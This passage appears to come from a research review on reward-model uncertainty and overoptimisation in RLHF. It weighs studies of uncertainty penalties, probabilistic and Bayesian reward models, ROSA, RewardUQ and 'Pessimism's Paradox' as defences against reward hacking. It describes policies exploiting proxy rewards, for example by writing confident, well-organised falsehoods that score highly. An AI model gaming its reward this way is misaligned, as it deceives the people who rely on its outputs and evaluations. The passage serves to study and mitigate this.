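On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline. With 512 candidates, it changes the chosen answer from wrong to right on at least 9.6 per cent of questions, so the prediction error, which measures uncertainty here, must have been higher for many of the answers that the reward model overrated. This happened without anyone describing the proxy's faults in advance.

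The other two columns are less favourable. The penalty still helps, but on BIG-Bench Hard accuracy falls by 7.5 points from its peak, and ignoring the reward model works twice as well at 512 candidates. An agent with correct beliefs would have given the reward model almost no weight there. The penalty can't do this by itself, because a prediction error that rises equally for every candidate doesn't change their order. The agent would also need to know that differences in reward are less informative on unfamiliar questions.

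Accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalty. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 71.2 per cent without the penalty, 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. The experimenters could see which weight worked because they had the exact answers. The choice of features mattered too. When the network learned to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy never rose above 74.9 per cent.

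Selecting by the penalty alone means choosing the most typical answer, so the method resembles the rules that keep an agent close to trusted behaviour. It has the same drawback, since it penalises an unusual answer even when it is right. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N selection in a simplified setting where the true reward is linear, under strong assumptions.

### A reward with its own spread

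In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used ordinary preference data. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the mean.

They measured uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than directly by its standard deviation. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart have an overlap of 0.61. If both standard deviations are 3, the overlap is 0.95, so the model barely distinguishes the better answer from the worse one.

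This measure may work poorly for answers with exceptionally high estimated rewards, which are the ones an optimiser selects. If the standard deviations stay at 1 but the means are 6 apart, the overlap is only 0.01, so such an answer will count as certain unless its standard deviation is also large.

Sun and colleagues tested the model under distribution shift by comparing its uncertainty on chat data with its uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Its uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar kinds of data than on chat. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models and a Bayesian ensemble each gave about the same uncertainty across all these kinds of data.

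However, unfamiliar data and wrong rewards are different things. On RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, the new model was right on 96 per cent of the reasoning questions but 50 per cent of the hard chat questions, no better than chance. Overall, it scored 84.2 per cent, against 82.9 for one ordinary reward model and 84.8 for the average of five.

In another, more direct test of when uncertainty fails, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training data. The model's uncertainty rose until about half the labels were wrong, then fell again. When most labels were wrong, the model confidently learned the reverse of what people preferred. The model's uncertainty can reveal inconsistent labels but not a consistent mistake, which is also why an agent watching a procrastinator becomes more confident the more it sees.

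The penalty did help in reinforcement learning. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the new model, it kept improving for longer and reached a higher maximum than with any other method, though it eventually declined too. This gives the sufficiency claim some support, because the training data contained no description of the proxy's faults.

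### Other ways to use a distribution over rewards

Bayesian methods can place a distribution over the parameters of a reward model instead. An early version, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), adds a normal distribution around a trained model's parameters and penalises rewards that vary widely across it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build a reward from hidden factors that can't be negative, with a prior under which only a few factors matter. They intend this to suppress false cues such as an answer's length or style, and report substantially less overoptimisation and more robustness under distribution shift. Their prior still encodes an assumption about the form of the proxy's errors, though it is much vaguer than a list of those errors. It would do little against a false cue strong enough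 to be one of the few factors the model keeps.

Agents can also respond to uncertainty about the reward by varying their behaviour. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ROSA, a method that trains a policy to spread its answers across those favoured by different possible reward functions, in proportion to each function's probability. In experiments that trained Gemma 2B on maths problems with an ensemble of noisy judges, ROSA coped better with the noise than ordinary training or pessimistic ensembles did. It also did better on unseen competition problems from AIME 2025, where a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right.

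That scoring method suits a policy that varies its answers, because one good guess is enough. It wouldn't suit a setting where one bad action can do lasting harm. The judges' errors were also noise that differed between judges, which averaging can reduce, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that all judges share.

### Doubt before and after optimisation

Designers can check a reward model's uncertainty against held-out human preferences before they use it. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses this check to compare four methods of estimating uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian final layer, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The experimenters trained models of different sizes on several sets of preferences and tested them on RewardBench.

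No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave most of the network unchanged did much better when the network had already been trained to judge answers. In the two models examined most closely, predicted probabilities differed from the true frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, so increasing their size brought diminishing returns.

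This is encouraging for ordinary answers, but the experimenters deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and a policy under optimisation stops producing ordinary answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as a case of decision-making with a misspecified model. An error model checked only on familiar actions may be wrong about unfamiliar ones, so good calibration on RewardBench doesn't guarantee good calibration on an optimised policy's answers.

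Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tracked how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed during optimisation. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on preference data, holding some more tightly than others to the original model. They then optimised each version against a proxy, the average of three smaller reward models, and measured the version's accuracy on GSM8K. They calculated damage by adding up the periods in which the proxy had risen by more than accuracy. From the least to the most tightly held version, damage was 31, 43 and 146, and average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09.

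Disagreement therefore rose with damage, even though the most tightly held version gave answers closer to the reward models' training data. If this held generally, disagreement would be a better warning than distance from familiar examples. But three versions would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The gap between proxy and true accuracy was also negative for most of training, which is the opposite of reward hacking. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of variety in the tightly held versions, yet they measured almost the same variety in all three. They also didn't penalise disagreement, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty would have prevented the damage.

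### What a gold reward leaves out

A gold reward model makes these experiments possible, but it is also a proxy. A policy might learn to write confident, well-organised falsehoods that both the proxy and the gold model score highly. The experiment would then count as a success even though people would be worse off.

Gold models also make the error easier to represent than it may be in reality. A gold model is a neural network that gives every answer a fixed score, so a proxy network of similar design can probably approximate it closely. Realizability is therefore a reasonable assumption for gold models, but less so for people, who may have no single utility function and may care about things that can't be seen in any answer on a screen.

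Exact answers to maths problems avoid the first difficulty, since nobody disputes whether the final number is right. But they measure only correctness, so they can't show how an uncertain agent would treat fragile values or a feature of the world its designers never thought of.

An imperfect gold model can distort the estimate of the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the gold score contains independent noise with variance τ², the judges appear to share an extra error with the same variance. Researchers can remove this effect by using two gold measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab used this method to try to guarantee a limit on the loss from choosing among many answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

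Good gold measures are also hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. On maths problems, the correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42. On open-ended prompts, which have no exact answer to check against, it was −0.21, so answers that one judge ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other.
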